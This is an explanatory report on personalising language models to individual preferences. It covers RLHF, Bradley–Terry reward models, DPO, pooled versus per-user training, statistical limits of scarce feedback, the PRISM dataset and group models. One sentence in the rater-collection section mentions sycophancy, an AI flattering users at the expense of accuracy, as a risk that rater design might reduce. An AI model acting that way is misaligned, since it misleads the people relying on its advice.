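# Personalising language models to individual preferences: scarce feedback and differing trade-offs

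## How language models learn from human ratings, and what changes for one person

Personalised alignment means adjusting a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants like ChatGPT, so that its responses suit the person using it. Developers of most assistants instead collect many people's judgements about which responses are better, combine them, and train one model for everybody. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that a model built this way serves an "average user" who may not exist. Researchers disagree about how much this harms real users and what to do instead, but nearly all their proposals modify one standard training method, which this section describes first.

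A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference fine-tuning on people's judgements, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method of preference fine-tuning. Researchers tried it on Atari games in 2017, OpenAI established its standard form for language models with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous.

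According to Lambert, preference fine-tuning is largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. Work on personalisation concentrates there because these preferences vary from person to person. The right length for an explanation, for example, depends on who asked, unlike the answer to a sum.

### Collecting comparisons

Lambert uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much answers can differ in format. One response is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom dark and quiet. The other is a page of headings and lists. In a preference comparison, one person, the rater, reads two responses to the same prompt, such as these, and picks the better one.

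Many interfaces also let raters record how much better one response is than the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties, though developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between the two responses before training. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen response is only the better of the two in the rater's view, and both may be wrong.

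The most popular models rely mainly on professional raters, who work from long instruction documents agreed between the developer and a data company. A small contract costs about $500,000. Ordinary users also provide some feedback when an assistant shows two responses side by side or offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The source of the feedback matters for personalisation because paid raters who follow instructions express the developer's priorities at least as much as their own.

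Lambert also notes that it is unsettled whether the person who rates the responses should be the person who wrote the prompt. Using different people might reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This is hard to do when personalising a model. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately about personalised responses, and concludes that ideally users should judge the responses personalised to them.

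### From comparisons to a score

To learn from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the one-sentence answer about sleep scores 2 and the long one scores 1. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and so raters should pick the short answer about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 would make it 95 times in 100, and a gap of zero is a coin toss. Only the gap counts: scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

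The rule is a convenient assumption. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which proposes a more general model of preference, points out that real preferences can be circular. For example, someone may prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Giving each fruit a single score cannot reproduce that pattern. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of the course accompanying Lambert's book, adds that preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number.

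The scores come from a reward model, a model trained on preference comparisons to give each response a score. Developers usually build one from the instruction-tuned language model itself, by adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then adjust the whole thing to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

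−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

With the scores above, this loss is 0.31 when a rater picks the short answer and 1.31 when a rater picks the long one. Training therefore changes the scores more after an unexpected choice than after an expected one. According to Lambert, reward models are usually trained on the data only once because they overfit easily.

The formula has no term for the rater, and pooled training fits it to everyone's comparisons together, with no record of who made which. If 60 of 100 raters choose the short answer and 40 choose the long one, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing the short answer is 0.6, which takes a score gap of about 0.41. If the raters split evenly, the best gap is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026)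 gives an example in which one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, and the shared scores come out about equal and suit neither.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pooled reward model learns a large gap between two responses' scores when raters agree on which is better, and no gap when they are evenly split. Gârbacea therefore goes too far in writing that such a model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. However, the pooled scores don't show whether evenly split raters have firm, opposing preferences or don't care either way. Personalisation would help raters with firm preferences a good deal, but would hardly help those who don't care.

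### From a score to different behaviour

In RLHF proper, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, pushing too hard on its scores yields responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In symbols, they look for the model π that maximises

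average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution. The best π gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Under that solution, the trained model may rarely give the answer a minority prefers. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split with a gap of 0.41, if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model would give the short answer 60% of the time with β = 1 and about 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so these figures only illustrate a tendency. Gârbacea criticises the same tendency in a similar case, where 60% of annotators like directness, 40% like caveats, and the finished model is direct with everyone.

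A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The system generates N responses to the same prompt, scores them all and shows the user the top one. This requires generating N times as much text for each answer, but it suits personalisation because a change of reward model takes effect at once, without retraining the language model. With either method, the result depends on how good the scores are. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can predict personal preferences, found that current ones struggle, and that those that did better on the test also tended to produce better responses under both best-of-N and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

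Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which its inventors published in May 2023, does without the separate reward model. The trick is to read the exact solution above backwards. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best model:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + c(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. DPO is simpler than RLHF, and it became popular after a few open models had shown good results with it. However, it does not solve the problem of pooling. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that DPO still assumes Bradley–Terry and still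 learns a reward, though implicitly, inside the language model.

### Adding the user to the formula

Personalisation makes one change. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user:

P(user u prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u)).

A model that computes such a score is a personalised reward model. The short answer about sleep may score 2 and the long one 1 for one user, and the reverse for another. The formula then predicts that the first user will pick the short answer 73% of the time and the second user will pick it 27% of the time. A pooled model could have learned only the average, 50%, from these two users.

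Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the goal as finding, for each user, the language model whose responses earn the highest expected r(x, y, u). In practice, these individual models share most of their weights, or are one model given different information about each user. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, add that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness come first for everyone, and that personal preferences count only within the bounds these set. Few people in the field argue for having no bounds, but deciding where they lie is hard.

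Knowledge of the user has to sit somewhere, and there are three main places for it.

A system can personalise a model's answers by putting a description of the user, past conversations or stated wishes in the prompt before each question. This needs no training, and the user can read and correct the text. But prompt space is limited, so long histories have to be summarised, and Gârbacea argues that prompts influence a model's surface behaviour more effectively than its underlying reasoning.

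In one approach, the system stores a short list of numbers for each user and feeds it to a shared model. In the simplest version, these numbers are trade-off weights, which express how much the user values each quality of a response relative to the others. Guan and colleagues write a user's overall judgement as the sum of the response's ratings on each quality, each multiplied by the user's weight for that quality. The list takes up almost no storage space. Whether a person can interpret it depends on how the training went.

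**Changing the model's weights** means training part of the model on the user's own data. A full copy for each person is too expensive, so researchers mostly train adapters, which are small add-on modules with less than 1% as many parameters as the model. This can change behaviour more deeply, but it risks overfitting to a few examples or damaging the model's general abilities.

These can go together, and Gârbacea expects that they will, with prompts for the immediate situation and training for tastes that last.

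### Preferences, facts and imitation

Personalisation can mean using facts about a person, following their preferences about how to answer, or imitating their style. When a woman asks an assistant for a dinner recipe, her nut allergy is a fact about her, while her liking for short recipes is a preference. If she then asks for an invitation that sounds as though she wrote it, the assistant has to imitate her style. An assistant could do well at any one of these and badly at the others, and someone who writes long, rambling emails may still want brief answers.

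Facts, imitation and preferences also need different tests. An evaluator can check whether the system recalls and uses a fact, compare its imitation with text the person wrote, and ask the person to choose between outputs to test a preference. Earlier work often did not separate them. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) treated the user's own writing and the user's judgements as alternative standards for personalised text. Xie and colleagues distinguish predicting what a user would write or do from trying to satisfy that user. They acknowledge that prediction can help with satisfaction, because people often like an assistant that remembers them, and what they do sometimes reveals what they want.

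This distinction matters when judging claims of success. Gârbacea supports the case for personalisation with gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text classification and generation. But LaMP contains no preference feedback, according to Guan and colleagues' list of benchmarks. The gains may therefore be real but poor evidence that users would choose the personalised answers.

Learning an individual's preferences is difficult for two reasons. First, each person gives very little feedback. Lee and colleagues point out that participants in PRISM, a public collection of rated chats, had only 5.7 conversations each on average. Second, people weigh the qualities of a response differently. One person may put empathy before precision and another the reverse, so no single way of scoring responses is right for both.

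Researchers have responded in four ways. Some think one shared model is nearly enough if its training feedback is diverse. Others would let users state their preferences or show them by example, and rely on the model to follow them. A third group takes a more mathematical approach and assumes that people differ along a few dimensions, each a reward function shared by all users, so a handful of comparisons can show where a new person falls. A fourth group uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many users so that it adapts quickly to the next one.

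## Why one person's feedback and trade-offs are hard to learn

Suppose someone sends an assistant a worrying blood test result and asks what it means. Response A is kind and reassuring but gives almost no medical detail. Response B sets out the likely causes and the next tests but offers no comfort. Response C does a fair amount of both. Two users weigh these qualities differently: Ana gives empathy a weight of 1 and precision a weight of 0.2, and Ben does the reverse. Each reward in the table is the response's empathy score times the user's empathy weight, plus its precision score times the user's precision weight.

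| Response | Empathy | Precision | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Their choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Ana picks C over A with probability σ(1.32 − 2.0), or 33.6%, and Ben does so with probability σ(1.32 − 0.4), or 71.5%. If a developer gathers comparisons from equal numbers of users like Ana and users like Ben, C beats A in 52.6% of them, and it beats B just as often. Training on the pooled comparisons therefore gives C the highest score, and a system that shows everybody the top-scoring response will show C, which neither type of user likes best. This is a sensible choice for a system that can give only one answer, because the average reward is 1.32 for C and 1.2 for A or B, but each user gets 1.32 instead of the 2.0 their preferred response would give.

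If 70% of the raters are Anas, A beats C in 55% of the pooled comparisons and beats B in 63%, so everybody gets A. This is Ana's favourite, but it gives Ben a reward of only 0.4 when 2.0 was available. The choice switches from C to A when Anas make up about 57% of the raters, so a few more Anas signing up can cut Ben's reward by more than two-thirds even though his preferences haven't changed. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people doesn't help him, because it only makes the estimate of 55% more precise.

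### What pooled training recovers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens in general when the data omit the reason for a disagreement. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is whether the rater is an Ana or a Ben. It could also be the instructions the rater was following, a lapse of attention, or the day of the week.

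They proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. With 70% Anas, A wins 59% of its comparisons on average, C 53% and B 38%, so the pooled scores rank A first, C second and B third.

Raising a response's score reduces the training loss as long as the model predicts fewer wins for that response than it actually had. The score is best when the response's predicted wins, added up over all the responses it was compared with, equal its actual wins. A response that wins more often therefore needs a higher score, regardless of who preferred it or how strongly.

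Pooling people's preferences sometimes does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people vary around the average in the same way for every response. The two rankings differ when a minority cares far more than the majority. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

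*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer one response, with a reward of 1 against 0.5 for the alternative, while the other 10% find the first response offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. The first response wins 56% of pooled comparisons, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5.

The same paper shows that the pooled ranking of two responses can depend on a third. In its example, half the users value response A at 6 and response B at 1, and the other half value A at 3 and B at 9. B ranks above A until the developer adds response C, which everyone values at 2. A then overtakes B, because the users who value B at 1 now usually choose C over it. A developer can therefore change which response wins by changing the set being compared, even if the raters stay the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable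 Social Choice* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the Borda count can also fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average reward from this data, even with unlimited comparisons, because a choice records which response a person preferred but not by how much. They also think that giving strong feelings their full weight would not always be an improvement, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Personalisation avoids some of this problem, because a system that can give Ben his own answer does not have to weigh his displeasure against Ana's pleasure.

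### Disagreement or indifference?

An even split between two responses can mean firm, opposing preferences or no preference at all, and adding a third response may not show which. With equal numbers of Anas and Bens, A and B split the pooled comparisons evenly and C beats each of them 52.6% of the time. A population of identical people who are indifferent between A and B and like C very slightly better, by 0.10 on the reward scale, would produce the same percentages. Personalisation would raise the rewards of Ana and Ben by half but would not help the identical people.

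*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes this argument in general form. In the standard setup, anonymous raters must pick one of two responses, even if they would rather answer "neither" or "I can't compare these". According to the paper, when data is collected this way, no better estimation method can separate the possible meanings of a disagreement.

The paper also analyses repeated answers from the same person. In the example, an Ana or a Ben who compares A with B twice gives the same answer both times 72% of the time, while the indifferent people do so only 50% of the time. So a second answer is useful if the developer knows that it came from the same person. The paper adds that a lasting disagreement isn't always a difference of values that deserves respect. Someone might, for instance, misread the instructions in the same way every time.

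Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context without knowing who the raters were. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, and 77% when it covered only harmlessness. When the two sets were mixed without labels, the figure fell to 53%.

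That is a useful warning sign for a developer, although it relies on assumptions about how the scores spread out. It shows which responses users disagree about but not which side any user is on, so a system still needs to know which comparisons are Ben's to give him what he wants.

### How much one comparison can reveal

Keeping each person's comparisons separate avoids confusing Ana's preferences with Ben's, but it leaves far less data for each of them.

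Suppose a system has to estimate just one of Ana's weights, w, which applies to a single quality. It shows her pairs of responses that differ only by one unit of that quality. She picks the response with more of it with probability p = σ(w), which is 73% if her weight is 1 and 55% if it is 0.2. In ten comparisons, she would pick that response about seven times on average in the first case and five or six times in the second, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

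Fisher information is the usual measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown number. It is high when a small change in the number would noticeably change what one expects to see, compared with the randomness in the observation. For a choice between two options, it is the square of the rate at which p changes with w, divided by the variance of the choice. The variance is p(1 − p). For the logistic function, the rate of change happens to be p(1 − p) as well, so

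information from one comparison = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/4. Independent comparisons add up, so n of them carry at most n/4. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is at least one divided by the square root of the information for any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average). Hence

standard error ≥ 1/√(n/4) = 2/√n.

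The standard error of a person's estimated weight is at least 0.63 after 10 comparisons and 0.2 after 100. Ana's and Ben's weights for precision differ by 0.8. After 10 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval would extend at least 1.2 in each direction, which is too wide to tell them apart. Narrowing it to 0.4 in each direction would take about 96 comparisons, all testing precision.

A system can do somewhat better by choosing its pairs well. When two responses differ by an amount g in the quality, the information from a comparison becomes g²p(1 − p). Larger differences help until the choice becomes so predictable that the answer adds little. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to decide which pairs raters should compare, describes the same tension between covering a wide range of features and choosing pairs whose outcome isn't trivial. If the true weight is 1, the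 best difference is about 2.4 units, and each comparison provides about 0.44 units of information. This lowers the standard error for 10 comparisons from 0.63 to 0.48. The gain is modest, and the system needs a fair idea of the weight beforehand to pick the right pairs.

An estimate can also beat the limit by leaning towards the population average, at the price of bias against unusual people.

### More qualities need more comparisons

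Ana and Ben have only two weights each. Real people may also care about length, humour, caution, formality and much else. If a person has d weights and the system divides n comparisons equally among them, each weight gets n/d comparisons, and the smallest possible standard error becomes

2/√(n/d) = 2√(d/n).

Scarce feedback and differing trade-offs make each other worse. Keeping the standard error at 0.2 takes 100 comparisons to estimate one weight and 2,000 to estimate twenty.

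| Weights to learn | 10 comparisons | 50 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 20 | – | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

The bottom row is close to what researchers attempt. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) try to personalise a model using fewer than 100 questions per user, because they consider it impractical to ask more. Their reward model has 20 features, each with its own weight. On one of their two datasets, which has 100 questions, they learned the weights from half of the answers. Their questions offer four responses instead of two and can vary several features at once, so the 1.26 in the table does not apply exactly, but 50 answers are still very few for learning 20 weights.

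It can help to compare answers that differ in several qualities at once. If every pair differed by one unit in each quality, in balanced combinations, each choice would give information about all the weights. The standard error could then stay near 2/√n for any number of weights, as long as the two answers in each pair were almost equally appealing. Such pairs are hard to find. Warm answers tend to be longer, for example, and if the warmer answer were always the longer one, no number of comparisons could separate a preference for warmth from a preference for length. Choices also become more predictable, and so less informative, when many differences favour the same answer.

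Even with perfectly chosen questions, each answer provides limited information. Suppose each of 20 weights could take only four values, and the user answered without noise. There would be 4²⁰ possible combinations of weights, about a trillion. Each answer to a two-way question can at best halve the number of candidates, so telling them all apart would take at least 40 questions.

### How much feedback real people gave

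The main public source of individual feedback is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected at the end of 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through an online platform for paid research. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. They then chatted with some of 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Every rating carries a code for the person who gave it, which makes the data useful for personalisation.

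The PRISM dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 5 conversations and 46 ratings for each of its 1,500 participants. According to the published version of the paper, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 104 participants never started a conversation, so the averages for the rest are 5.7 and 49. The whole task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Most users of an assistant would put less effort into rating it.

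At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the participant's prompt. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two responses at each turn. An average participant's 46 ratings cover about 19 sets of responses, which yield up to 48 pairs. Many of these pairs are not independent, because someone who rates one response above a second, and the second above a third, has already ranked the first above the third. Unlike bare choices, though, ratings can indicate how strong a preference is, since a gap of 60 points suggests a stronger preference than a gap of 5.

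Even if all 48 pairs were independent comparisons with a difference of one unit, the standard error would be at least 0.41 when estimating two weights and 1.29 when estimating twenty. Several features of the data make the actual error larger.

About 70% of PRISM's judgements come from the later turns, where both responses were from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these responses were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and that their ratings were closer together. When a choice is already close, halving the difference between two responses leaves about a quarter of the information, because information depends on the square of that difference. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer to stop length from distorting the ratings, so PRISM contains little evidence about who likes long answers.

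The range of subjects is narrow too. Participants started fewer than six conversations each on average, and later turns mostly stayed on the subject of the opening prompt. The prompts in the whole dataset fall into 22 broad topics, such as abortion, travel and recipes. Some prompts are nearly identical. Kirk and colleagues found one cluster in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. This repetition is useful for comparing people, and participants still disagreed when the prompt was effectively the same. But Ana's views on two answers about God are little help in predicting how she would like an assistant to explain a blood test.

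The ratings are also noisy. The researchers acknowledge that a sliding scale demands more thought than a simple choice and that people use it inconsistently. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 returning participants to both rate and rank the same four conversations. The rating and ranking agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Rating and ranking are slightly different tasks, so some of the mismatch may not be carelessness. But if a person does click at random a fifth of the time, a close comparison loses 36% of its information, and the person needs over 50% more comparisons to make up for it.

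Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the 21 models by their preferences. Samples of that size were so noisy that the collective preference scores were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. Part of that noise comes from real differences between people, which would not affect one person's own ranking. But one person supplies only about 49 ratings, compared with nearly 5,000 from a hundred people.

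### Tastes that change with the task and over time

The calculations so far assume that Ana's weights are fixed. Guan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants professional answers in technical discussions and empathetic ones in casual conversation. They add that one quality can change how much a user values another. Someone who usually likes short answers may want a long one when it is highly professional, which a fixed weight for length cannot express. Most studies still use fixed weights because they are simpler.

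Such changes cause the problem of hidden context even when all the feedback comes from one person. Suppose Ana has her weights in the table when she asks about her health, but Ben's weights when she asks about her taxes. If half her feedback is on each subject, a system that fits one set of weights to all of it will estimate that she values empathy and precision equally. It will then always show her C, for a reward of 1.32 instead of 2.0. Learning separate weights for each subject would fix this, but it would double the number of weights and so raise the smallest standard error by about 40%.

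PRISM offers some evidence that context matters. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold some conversations on controversial subjects, some on their values, and some on anything they liked. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked highly in the controversial conversations and poorly in the open-ended ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This doesn't prove that people valued different qualities in different conversations, because a model may be better at debating than at giving recipes. The qualities participants called important in the survey also correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing a model after a conversation. The researchers suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may explain this weak correlation.

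The little evidence available suggests that change over the years is a smaller problem. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the instructions they had written for an AI system two years earlier, in 2023. Of these participants, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits, most of them small. Agreement was high even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. However, people can easily keep endorsing their own general statement that an assistant should be factual and polite. The result doesn't show that they would make the same choices between particular responses, and a reward model learns from those choices.

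### The new-user problem

All these difficulties are greatest when a person first uses a system. The system must answer them before it has any feedback from them, which is known as the new-user problem, and it usually has to treat them as average. The personalised model in PRISM-X, for example, uses one generic profile for everyone who was not in its training data. If 70% of people were like Ana, Ben would get A until the system had learned his preferences.

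A system can learn faster if it can assume that people resemble one another. Suppose it is built on the assumption that every user has either Ana's preferences or Ben's, and that 70% have Ana's. It then only has to work out whose preferences a user shares, instead of measuring the user's weights. When choosing between A and B, Ben picks B 83% of the time and Ana picks it 17% of the time. If a new user picks B on two separate occasions, the probability that the user is like Ben rises from 30% to 91%.

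That speed depends on the assumption being right. A third user, Cleo, gives empathy and precision a weight of 0.6 each. She is indifferent between A and B, and her favourite is C. A quarter of the time she would pick B twice in a row by chance, and the system would then assign a 91% probability to her being Ben.

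## View one: a shared model trained on diverse feedback is nearly enough

If the system mistakes Cleo for Ben because it acts on too little evidence, she ends up slightly worse off than if it had ignored her answers. It shows her B, for a reward of 1.2, whereas a pooled model trained on equal numbers of Anas and Bens would have shown her C, her favourite, for a reward of 1.32.

The case for pooling is that one shared model, trained on feedback from a varied enough population, will suit most people about as well as individual models trained on the little feedback each person provides. Few researchers claim that pooling is ideal, but Kirk and colleagues found some support for this case in PRISM-X, whose participants only slightly preferred a model fitted to their own ratings to one trained on everybody's. They saw no "diversity alignment tax", in which feedback from people who want contradictory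 things makes a model worse for each of them. They suggest that most users share enough preferences to benefit from one another's feedback.

### What people have in common

Almost everyone prefers an answer that is correct, clear and on the subject. Suppose a user's score for a response is the sum of a common part, shared by all users, and a personal part. Suppose also that, across pairs of responses, the differences in the two parts are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 for the common part and 0.5 for the personal part. Personal taste then reverses the common ranking in only about 8% of pairs, so a model that had learned the common part perfectly would rank the other 92% as the user does.

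That figure depends heavily on which responses the system chooses between. Two answers from a strong model are probably both correct and clear, so their common parts differ less. If that standard deviation falls to 0.5, personal taste reverses the ranking in a quarter of pairs. Pooled feedback is therefore more useful for filtering out bad answers than for choosing among good ones. Personal differences should matter more as assistants improve.

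Kirk and colleagues point out that users with different preferences tend to write different prompts, so a pooled model can learn which kind of answer suits which kind of prompt without any record of who is asking. Suppose 80% of the people who write "I'm frightened by this blood test" are Anas, and 80% of those who write "List the causes of this result" are Bens. With the same three kinds of answer available, a pooled reward model will score A highest for the first prompt and B highest for the second. The average reward is then 1.68, compared with 1.32 if everybody gets C.

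This may partly explain the small margin in PRISM-X. The researchers note that if participants returned to the topics and style of their conversations two years earlier, the pooled model may in effect have already been personalised to them. The result would then show how much prompts reveal about people, rather than that people want the same things. The model also can't use prompts to distinguish people with different preferences who ask the same question. If Ben writes like a frightened Ana, the model gives him A, for a reward of 0.4.

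### When the average is the better guess

The clearest advantage of pooling is that it reduces the effect of noise in individual feedback. An estimate of one weight from n well-chosen comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n, or a variance of about 4/n. Suppose the true weight varies across people with a variance of 0.25. The standard deviation is then 0.5, slightly more than the 0.4 in a population that is half Anas and half Bens.

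A system that ignores Ana's feedback and uses the population mean has an average squared error of 0.25, however many comparisons she makes. A system that relies on her feedback alone has an error of 4/n. It can also blend the two, giving her own estimate a share k and the population mean the remaining 1 − k. The average error of the blend is

k² · 4/n + (1 − k)² · 0.25.

The left-hand term is the noise in her answers, and the right-hand term is the bias from treating her as more typical than she is. The total is smallest when k = 0.25/(0.25 + 4/n), so her own feedback gets more weight as it accumulates.

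| Comparisons | Error of population mean | Error of own estimate | Error of best blend | Share given to own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.222 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.190 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.154 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.061 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 86% |

With fewer than 16 comparisons for a given weight, the population mean is a better guess than an estimate based only on that person's comparisons. A system that divides comparisons equally among 20 weights would need 320 per person to reach this threshold, but an average PRISM participant supplied at most 48.

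Scarce feedback is a strong reason not to learn from the individual alone, but the individual's feedback is still useful. The blend has the lowest average error in every row. After ten comparisons its error is 38% below that of the population mean, and even two comparisons help a little. PRISM-X trains its personalised model in a similar way, with a loss that combines a part based on each person's own profile and a part based on a generic one.

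The blend doesn't improve the guess for everyone. If weights follow a bell curve, the blend after ten comparisons is a worse guess than the population mean for the about 46% of people whose true weight lies within 0.31 of the mean. Someone exactly at the mean has an expected error of 0.06 instead of zero. For someone two standard deviations away, the blend cuts the error from 1.0 to 0.44.

The result also depends on how much people differ. With a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the population mean is more accurate than the individual estimate until 80 comparisons, and blending the two after ten comparisons reduces the error by only 11%. With a variance of 1, the individual estimate is more accurate after four. To measure this variance, a developer has to record who made each comparison, which pooled training does not do.

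### One model per group

A compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person is to train a model for each group of similar users. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early theoretical account of this approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They describe a trade-off between bias, which comes from treating different people alike, and variance, which comes from training each model on less data.

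Their method first uses everyone's comparisons to learn a common set of features for describing responses. It then looks for K reward models that make the following sum as large as possible:

sum over users of [ the highest, over the K models, of the log-probability of that user's choices ].

Each user's feedback counts towards the model that best predicts their choices. In practice, the method alternates between working out which model fits each user and retraining the models accordingly. Nobody has to define the groups in advance or ask users about their age or nationality.

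Park and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much reward users lose, on average, compared with the best model for each of them. Leaving out constants and some further terms, it is

(K · d · log(n/d)/n + D²)^(1/4),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per person, and D measures how far users' preferences differ from those of their group. Adding groups increases the part that contains K and reduces D. The fourth root makes progress slow. When the K part dominates, halving the limit takes roughly 16 times as many comparisons from each person, and recruiting more people does not reduce that part at all. The proof has to allow for every possible way of assigning users to groups, so actual results could be better than the limit suggests.

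The researchers tested the method on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used 5,373 comparisons from each of the five workers who had made the most, and divided the workers into two groups. With Llama 3 8B, the group models predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a pooled model did. However, each worker supplied over 100 times as many comparisons as an average PRISM participant, so the test provides little evidence about users who give scarce feedback.

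Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried the approach on 21 workers from the same dataset, again in two groups. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports no significance test. It also gives a single pooled figure instead of one for each group, which leaves open whether one group's comparisons were easier to predict. The paper calls the work preliminary.

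*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from a related field. It used 40 datasets in 18 languages in which several people had labelled texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. The researchers grouped the labellers by how often they agreed with one another. Models of these groups outperformed both a model of the majority label and separate models of each person. One reason for grouping is that some people label very few texts. In one dataset, contributions ranged from 3 texts to 4,800. But Belay and colleagues judged the models by how well they recovered the majority label, so grouping may have helped to predict the majority without serving dissenting labellers any better.

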